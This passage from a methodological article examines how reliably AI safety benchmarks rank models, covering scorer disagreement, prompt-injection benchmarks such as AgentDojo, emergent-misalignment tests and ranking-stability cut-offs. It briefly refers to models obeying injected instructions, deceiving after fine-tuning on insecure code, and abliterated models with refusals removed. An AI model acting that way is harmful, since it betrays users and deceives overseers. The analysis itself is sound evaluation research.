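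Other differences are too large to be due to chance. On AgentDojo, Grok 4.20 had the lowest unsafe rate, with an interval of 34 to 46 percent, while three other models were at 100 percent. But Grok 4.20 had the highest unsafe rate on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench.

AgentDojo covers several kinds of work, including banking and travel, and its model rankings on four of them also agreed with each other, at a τ of 0.76 to 0.92. Li, Fung and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the 100 percent rates reflect real vulnerability. The agreement makes chance an unlikely explanation, but all four rankings depend on the same scoring procedure. If someone had reversed the scale by mistake, so that 100 percent meant that every attack had failed, the rankings would agree just as well. The results don't show that this happened, but agreement within AgentDojo can't rule it out.

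### Separating the requests from the scorer

Two benchmarks can disagree because their requests differ or because they score responses differently. A crossed evaluation separates these causes. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) ran one on five benchmarks whose makers all based their harm categories on AI companies' usage policies. The study collected 13 open-weight models' responses to each benchmark's requests, then scored every response with all five benchmarks' scorers. A scorer here means the judge together with its instructions and scale.

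ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer marked 97 percent of the responses to that benchmark's requests as unsafe, while the other four scorers marked between about 12 and 45 percent of the same responses. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of their rankings because it hardly distinguished one model from another.

Changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the requests did, with median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 percentage points respectively. The pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, and the paper calls it suggestive.

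The top and bottom of the ranking were stable. Gemma-2-IT was always among the three safest models, and two "abliterated" models, which had been altered to stop them refusing requests, were always among the four least safe. In the middle, a model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places. The six most stable models' ranks had standard deviations of 0.78 or less, compared with 1.3 to 2.6 for the other seven.

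Khan and Hadfield-Menell then used a method that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. If benchmarks really measure fraud, for example, their fraud rankings should resemble one another. These rankings should also agree with each other more closely than a single benchmark's fraud ranking agrees with its rankings for other harms, even though rankings from the same benchmark share a scorer and style of request. The table gives the average ρ for both comparisons.

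| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
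| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four harms pass, all by small margins. For these four, different benchmarks rank models similarly, but each benchmark also ranks models similarly across harms. The rankings may mostly reflect how readily each model complies with requests in general, rather than anything specific to fraud or adult content.

The abliterated models probably raise the correlations too, as weak models do in any panel. If two models always took the bottom two places in the same order, a ρ of 0.84 over all 13 models would correspond to 0.74 over the other 11.

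The last three harms clearly fail, and noise from too few items is unlikely to be the main reason. Within a benchmark, the privacy ranking has an average ρ of 0.685 with the rankings for other harms, which would be impossible if the privacy ranking were mostly random. Each benchmark's privacy items therefore measure something consistently, but what they measure differs between benchmarks.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the requests on which scorers disagreed most. One type asked how surveillance cameras could be used to obtain private information. Some scorers penalised any substantial explanation, while others counted a response as harmful only if it gave practical steps.

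### Different properties or poor measurement

Benchmarks may disagree because they measure different real properties. For example, an agent that refuses harmful tasks may still follow instructions hidden in an email. If this explanation is right, the benchmarks are unlikely to rank models in the same order. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* similarly argues that checking safety benchmarks against one another makes little sense because they target different kinds of harm.

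Domingues and colleagues compared EMERGE with an older test that measures emergent misalignment with eight questions, using the same fine-tuned models, judges and thresholds for both. The two tests ranked the eight models similarly (ρ = 0.88) but put 21 percent of pairs of training datasets in opposite orders. Fine-tuning on insecure code increased discrimination, but the misalignment rate on the eight questions was zero. Among models with the same result on the older test, deception was the behaviour that differed most often. The older test seems to measure the amount of misbehaviour fairly well but to miss some kinds.

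The other explanation is that at least one benchmark measures its property badly. Its judge may be wrong, or its items may be too easy or too few. For instance, 67 of the 77 models in the study of six benchmarks scored above 95 percent on a set of hostile conversations from Anthropic, which left little room to separate them.

Both explanations can be true of the same pair of benchmarks, but some kinds of evidence would help to tell them apart.

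| Evidence | Benchmarks measure different properties | A benchmark measures badly |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation after allowing for unreliable scores | Stays low | Rises, if random error is the cause |
| Same responses, different reasonable scorers | Each benchmark's ranking changes little | A ranking changes a lot |
| Two benchmarks of the same risk | Agree | May disagree |
| Careful human labels | Match the judges on both benchmarks | Differ from a judge |
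| Behaviour in real use | Each benchmark predicts its own kind of harm | A benchmark predicts little |

The first check needs only each benchmark's reliability. By Angoff's result for tests that share no items, if two benchmarks measure the same property, their scores correlate at √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, that is 0.45, so an observed correlation of 0.45 would be no reason to think the properties differ. If both reliabilities were 0.95, the same correlation would be strong evidence that the properties differ. The removal test supplies the reliabilities, but it can't detect a judge's consistent bias, so a biased benchmark would look as if it measured a separate property.

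The evidence from the agent benchmarks is mixed. AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench concern different risks, so they may disagree because they measure different properties. That explanation is less natural for AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both test prompt injection, yet three models failed every time on one and never on the other. But the two benchmarks use different attacks, and a model might resist one kind and not the other. Running both sets of attacks in the same environment, with the same scorer, would help show whether the attacks explain the disagreement.

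Models with a known difference in safety provide another check. Abliterated models should score as less safe than the originals on any test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and a benchmark that fails to show this probably has a fault. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) studies safety audits without correct answers to compare against. In these audits, one AI model questions the target model and another judges the conversation. The paper calculates how much of the variation in scores came from each of the three models. For "concerning" behaviour, the target accounted for the most variation, whether the targets were ordinary models, abliterated models or both. For "admirable" behaviour, the target did not clearly account for the most. One audit can therefore measure some properties well and others poorly. Checks of this kind are better at finding serious faults than at confirming the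 order of two similar models.

Agreement between two safety benchmarks doesn't prove that they measure safety well, because both could be rewarding more capable models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier research in which scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability.

The most direct evidence would come from real use. If prompt-injection attacks later succeeded more often against models that did badly on AgentDojo than against other models in similar jobs, that would support AgentDojo's ranking without relying on its own judge or definitions. Li, Fung and colleagues reviewed 40 agent-safety benchmarks and report that the field does not yet check results against incidents in deployment.

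## How high a correlation counts as stable

AI evaluation has no agreed cut-off for calling a ranking stable. Some researchers, including the team that shortened six safety benchmarks, look for a Spearman correlation (ρ) above 0.90. Qian and colleagues use Kendall's correlation (τ) and call anything above 0.7 high. Others report a correlation such as 0.95 or 0.987 and call it sufficient without naming a cut-off.

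Psychologists and search-engine researchers have used explicit cut-offs for longer, but developed them for other kinds of data. To judge whether a cut-off suits a benchmark, we need to know what equally good models would score on the same test.

### The correlation stability coefficient

The most complete rule comes from network psychology, which treats symptoms as nodes in a network and connects two symptoms if they tend to occur together even after allowing for all the others. Psychologists rank the symptoms by how central they are, sometimes to decide which to treat. "Strength" adds up a symptom's direct connections, "closeness" measures how near it is to all the others, and "betweenness" counts how often it lies on the shortest path between two others.

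In *Estimating Psychological Networks and their Accuracy*, Epskamp, Borsboom and Fried (2016) test the stability of symptom rankings by removing people from the dataset at random. The people correspond to a benchmark's items, and the symptoms to its models.

1. Choose several shares of people to remove. The default in their software is ten shares and 1,000 subsets.
2. For each subset, estimate the network again and correlate the new centrality values with the original ones.
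3. For each share, check whether at least 95 percent of the correlations are 0.7 or higher.
4. Report the largest share that passes. This is the correlation stability coefficient.

A coefficient of 0.4 means that removing 40 percent of the people still leaves a 95 percent chance of a correlation of at least 0.7. Epskamp and colleagues recommend a coefficient of at least 0.25 and preferably above 0.5.

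The 0.7 comes from the statistician Jacob Cohen's conventions for effect sizes, where it counts as very large. A correlation between a dataset and part of itself is not directly comparable, because the people they share raise it. The researchers took 0.25 and 0.5 from their own simulations and call these values "somewhat arbitrary". They say the method tests the order of the symptoms but do not specify whether the correlation is Spearman's or Pearson's, which uses the values themselves rather than their ranks. The choice matters little in a large panel, since a Pearson correlation of 0.70 corresponds to a Spearman's ρ of about 0.68.

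The table gives the coefficients for two of their datasets and for a third from Epskamp and Fried's *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks* (2016).

| Data | Strength | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 simulated people, 8 equally central nodes | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 359 women with trauma symptoms, 17 symptoms | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 221 people with trauma symptoms, 20 symptoms | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

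In the simulated data, some nodes looked more central than others purely by chance, and the low coefficients correctly indicated that the order should not be interpreted. For the 359 women, Epskamp and colleagues conclude that the order by strength is interpretable "with some care" but the other two orders are not.

Passing the higher cut-off doesn't mean individual symptoms differ. In the group of 221 people, strength passed 0.5, but Epskamp and Fried found few significant differences between symptoms. *Symptom interactions of insomnia, anxiety, and depression in early pregnancy* (2026) uses a separate test to check whether the highest-ranked symptoms stand out. A benchmark maker who reported the coefficient would likewise need a separate test to check whether the leading model stands out.

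Later users have turned the advice into labels. The bootnet help page, *Correlation stability coefficient*, repeats the two cut-offs but omits the word "arbitrary". The pregnancy study calls values from 0.25 "moderate", while *The Relationship Between Anxiety, Depressive Symptoms, and Psychological Crisis in College Students* (2026) calls values from 0.25 to 0.50 "good". Both call values above 0.5 "strong".

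The coefficient also depends on which shares the researcher tries removing. *Beyond sum scores* (2026), a study of personality and self-injury, removed at most 75 percent of the people and obtained a coefficient of 0.75, which the paper correctly interprets as "at least 0.75". CompanionBench, the ranking of 28 AI companions, would similarly have a coefficient of at least 0.80. Its lowest ρ was 0.939 with 80 percent of the conversations removed, the largest share Liu and colleagues tried.

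### What the coefficient would mean for a benchmark

Epskamp and colleagues based their cut-offs on networks of ten nodes. When the nodes were equally central, about 75 percent of the coefficients were below 0.25 and most were below 0.5. Larger samples did not lower the coefficients. The earlier formula for equally good models would predict this, because it depends on the share of items kept and not on the number of items.

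Benchmark scores are usually simple averages, which respond to removal differently from centrality values. If the models are equally good and a test keeps a share a of the items, removal adds an error to each score with a variance (1 − a)/a times that of the full-set scores. The coefficient is the largest share removed at which at most 5 percent of draws give a correlation below 0.7. The table shows approximate results for Pearson's correlation. Spearman's would give somewhat lower coefficients in small panels.

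| Models | Typical coefficient if all are equal | Equal panels that reach 0.25 | Reliability at which a panel typically reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.26 | 52% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 61% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 87% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.42 | nearly all | 0.28 |

The minimum of 0.25 is therefore too low for benchmarks. About a quarter of Epskamp and colleagues' equal networks passed it, but about 60 percent of benchmarks with ten equal models would pass.

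The preferred value of 0.5 works better as a test of whether the models differ at all, since only about 1 percent of panels of equally capable models, at these sizes, would reach it. But it doesn't establish that the ranking is accurate. With 100 models, a benchmark can typically reach 0.5 when its reliability is only 0.28, which means most of the variation in scores comes from the choice of items.

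In Ling and colleagues' study of 20 models, GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had a reliability of about 0.79, which implies a coefficient of roughly 0.7. Psychologists would call that strong, but a new set of equally good questions would reverse the order of about one pair of models in five.

Part of the problem is that 0.7 is a low correlation for a ranking. With 20 models and a ρ of 0.7, a model typically moves 4.5 places. Users can choose another threshold in the software. With a threshold of 0.95, a large panel of equal models would have a coefficient of only about 0.10, and a coefficient of 0.5 would require a reliability of about 0.89.

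### The 0.9 rule in search-engine research

Researchers who compare search engines often treat two rankings as "effectively equivalent" if τ is at least 0.9. *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008) traces this rule to *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents* (Voorhees, 2001).

Information retrieval researchers evaluate search engines on test collections, which consist of documents, search topics and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. Many come from TREC, a series of workshops organised by NIST. People disagree about relevance, so NIST checked whether using different judges would change the ranking of search engines. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) reports very high correlations between the rankings and concludes that comparisons of search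 engines are stable despite the disagreement.

Other researchers then used the 0.9 rule to justify methods that take less work, such as judging fewer documents. They considered the resulting ranking good enough if its τ with the ranking from the full set of judgments reached 0.9.

A τ of 0.9 means that 5 percent of pairs are in opposite orders. With ten systems, at most two of the 45 pairs can reverse. With 100 systems, 247 of the 4,950 pairs can reverse. The top ten contain only 45 of those pairs, so their order could be completely reversed and τ would still be 0.98 if no other pairs changed.

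Yilmaz and colleagues found examples of this problem. In one, assessors judged only the first six documents each system returned. The resulting ranking had a τ of 0.898 with the full ranking, but only 0.156 among the ten best systems. In another, the relevance judgments covered only the documents found by a single search run that involved a person. The τ was 0.954, but the top-ranked system was actually the 11th best.

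They propose an alternative, AP correlation, that gives more weight to the top. For N systems it is

τ(AP) = 2/(N − 1) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1

where the sum runs from the second place to the last, and C(i) is the number of systems above place i that really belong above the system there. Suppose eight systems have the true order 1 to 8. One method gives 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 and another gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6. Each reverses five pairs, so τ is 0.64 for both. AP correlation is 0.24 for the first method, which gets the top wrong, and 0.77 for the second. In the example where the 11th-best system came first, AP correlation was 0.864 instead of 0.954.

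Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, also warn that decisions based on such thresholds are less reliable than researchers assumed. One problem is that including some very poor search engines raises τ, just as including weak models raises ρ on a benchmark.

The rule is still much harder to pass than a ρ cut-off of 0.9. With a tenth of the items removed, equally good models would average a τ of 0.80 and fail. They would reach 0.9 only if the test removed less than about 2.5 percent of the items.

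### The cut-offs in Benchmark²

In Benchmark², Qian and colleagues measure stability as the average τ between pairs of random samples. They call values above 0.7 high, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and below 0.5 low, but give no source for these cut-offs. Their shortened benchmarks scored 0.76 for mathematics, 0.73 for general reasoning and 0.58 for knowledge and understanding, an average of 0.69.

These figures come from a harder comparison than the higher correlations that other papers report. The shortened benchmarks contained about 35 percent of the original items. If two random samples each contain 35 percent of a benchmark's items, their rankings of equally good models would have an average τ of only 0.23. A τ of 0.7 between samples of this size implies a full-set reliability of about 0.93, and a τ of 0.5 implies about 0.78. A "moderate" correlation can therefore come from a fairly reliable ranking.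 The conversion is approximate because Qian and colleagues chose the items for their quality instead of at random.

The same paper shows how much τ depends on which rankings are compared. Qian and colleagues found an average τ of 0.93 between the shortened benchmarks and the full ones, but 0.69 between samples.

They also use τ to compare different benchmarks in the same field, where they call a value between 0.4 and 0.7 moderate. A τ of 0.45 is therefore moderate for agreement between benchmarks but low for stability. It makes sense to expect less agreement between two different benchmarks, but a reader who saw only the number wouldn't know which label applied.

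### Reliability standards in testing

Educational and psychological testing has conventions for reliability itself. Under a widely used rule of thumb, usually traced to the psychologist Jum Nunnally, a reliability of 0.7 is acceptable in the early stages of research, and 0.8 is required in established research. Important decisions about individuals require at least 0.9 and preferably 0.95. The required value is higher where a mistake would do more harm.

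The next table shows what each level would mean for a benchmark with many models. The last two columns give the average ρ expected from a removal test.

| Reliability | ρ with a new set of items | Pairs reversed by a new set | ρ with 10% removed | ρ with half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 25% | 0.982 | 0.867 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 20% | 0.988 | 0.905 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 14% | 0.994 | 0.949 |
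| 0.95 | 0.95 | 10% | 0.997 | 0.974 |

Choosing one model to use is more like making a decision about an individual than studying general trends, so 0.9 is the more appropriate minimum. In a removal test, this minimum corresponds to a ρ of about 0.95 with half the items removed, but 0.994 with a tenth removed.

Even with a reliability of 0.95, one pair of models in ten is likely to switch order on a new set of items. Most of those pairs will be models ranked close together, which may include the top two.

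### Why the same number means different things

The table below applies several cut-offs to the removal test. The third column gives the average result for equally good models, and the fourth gives the reliability a benchmark needs for its average result to reach the cut-off. All the figures assume a large panel except those for the stability coefficient, which are for 20 models.

| Cut-off | Test | Equal models | Reliability at the cut-off |
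|---|---|---|---|
| ρ of 0.90 | 10% removed, compared with the full set | 0.94 | none needed |
| ρ of 0.95 | 10% removed, compared with the full set | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| ρ of 0.90 | Half removed, compared with the full set | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| ρ of 0.95 | Half removed, compared with the full set | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| τ of 0.90 | 10% removed, compared with the full set | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| τ of 0.90 | Half removed, compared with the full set | 0.50 | 0.97 |
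| τ of 0.70 | Two samples of 35% compared | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Stability coefficient of 0.25 | Share removed varies | 0.33 | none needed |
| Stability coefficient of 0.50 | Share removed varies | 0.33 | 0.51 |

A benchmark with no real differences between its models would pass the first rule on average. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 hardly helps, because a reliability of 0.12 is enough to pass. But the same cut-off is demanding when the test removes half the items.

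Cut-offs for ρ and τ are not interchangeable. In a large panel, a ρ of 0.90 corresponds to a τ of about 0.72, and a ρ of 0.95 to a τ of about 0.81. A τ of 0.90 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.986. An AI researcher who applied the search-engine cut-off of 0.90 to ρ instead of τ would therefore be using a much weaker standard.

A given ρ cut-off is also stricter when the panel has fewer models. With five models, a single draw passes a cut-off of 0.95 only if the order is unchanged, but with 28 it can pass even if the models typically move 2.5 places.

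A rule must also specify which statistic across the draws has to meet the cut-off. With a fifth of its conversations kept, CompanionBench passes a cut-off of 0.95 if the rule uses the mean ρ and fails if it uses the lowest. A fixed percentile is better than the lowest value because the lowest value depends on the number of draws. Epskamp and colleagues in effect use the 5th percentile, and Perlitz and colleagues' Decision Impact on Reliability uses roughly the 2.5th.

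A correlation between two separate benchmarks should be judged by a different standard from one in a removal test. *SemBench* ranks 12 models by how well they define words, and compares the ranking with one from Word-in-Context, an older test of whether models can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The English rankings had a ρ of 0.93, which stayed above 0.9 with random subsets of a few hundred items. Because the two tests share no items, overlap did not raise this correlation. It is much stronger evidence than a ρ of 0.93 between a benchmark and nine tenths of itself, which is slightly below what a large panel of equally able models would produce.

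The paper also accepts lower values in other languages, calling a ρ of 0.765 in Spanish promising and noting that a ρ of 0.657 in Basque is still statistically significant. With 12 models, any ρ above about 0.59 is significantly different from zero at the 5 percent level. Significance is a reasonable minimum for comparing two separate benchmarks, but it is useless for a removal test, where ρ would be far above zero even if the models did not really differ.

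### Setting the cut-off from the data

Some researchers calculate a threshold for each dataset instead of using a universal one. In *Benchmark Transparency*, Kovatchev and Lease (2024) examined whether the kind of items in a test changes the ranking of models. They used published results from 125 models on SQuAD, a set of reading questions, and their own results from ten models on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

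They first drew 200 random subsets, each with 10 percent of the items, and used their rankings to find the range of τ that chance would produce. Then they sorted the items by six properties, such as difficulty and length, and divided each sorted list into ten equal parts. They counted a part as significantly changing the ranking if its τ fell outside the chance range at the 5 percent level.

| Property used to sort the items | SQuAD: parts with a different ranking | MNLI: parts with a different ranking |
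|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between human annotators | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Difficulty | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| How well items separate models | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Ambiguity | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Length | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| How unexpected the text is | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Expected by chance | 0.5 of 10 | 0.5 of 10 |

This threshold accounts for the share of items kept, the number of models and the gaps between them, as the random subsets of TruthfulQA did. It can show that difficult questions rank models differently from a typical mix of questions, but not that the full-set ranking is reliable. If the models were equally good, rankings from the random subsets would differ widely from the full-set ranking, and the threshold would be low.

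Kovatchev and Lease suggest that the MNLI ranking changed less often than the other dataset's partly because it had only ten models. With so few models, τ varies more from one random subset to another, so a real change is harder to detect.

Urbano and Marrero instead estimate how closely a ranking of search engines matches the true one. For each pair of systems, they estimate the probability p that the true order is the opposite of the observed order. In the simplest version, p depends on the average difference between the two systems and its standard error. The expected correlation is then

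τ = 1 − 2 × (average of p over all pairs)

If one model leads another by 1.8 points with a standard error of 1.6, the probability p that the pair ends up in the wrong order is about 0.13. If every pair had the same p, the expected τ would be 0.74. A benchmark maker could calculate the expected τ from the existing table of scores. Requiring a τ of 0.9 would mean accepting that about 5 percent of pairs are in the wrong order.

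Urbano and Marrero checked their estimates on 30,000 simulated test collections in which they knew the true order. The estimated τ was typically off by 0.035 with 50 search topics and by about 0.065 with ten. They also tried the split-half method, extrapolating the results to the full number of topics. Its errors were larger, and one version overestimated τ by about 0.055 regardless of the number of topics.

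Their own estimates also tended to be too high, especially with few topics, probably because they treat gaps that arose by chance as real, as the bootstrap does. If all the models were equal, p would average 0.25 and the estimated τ would be about 0.5, although no order would be correct. A benchmark maker who uses this estimate should therefore compare it with 0.5 instead of zero.
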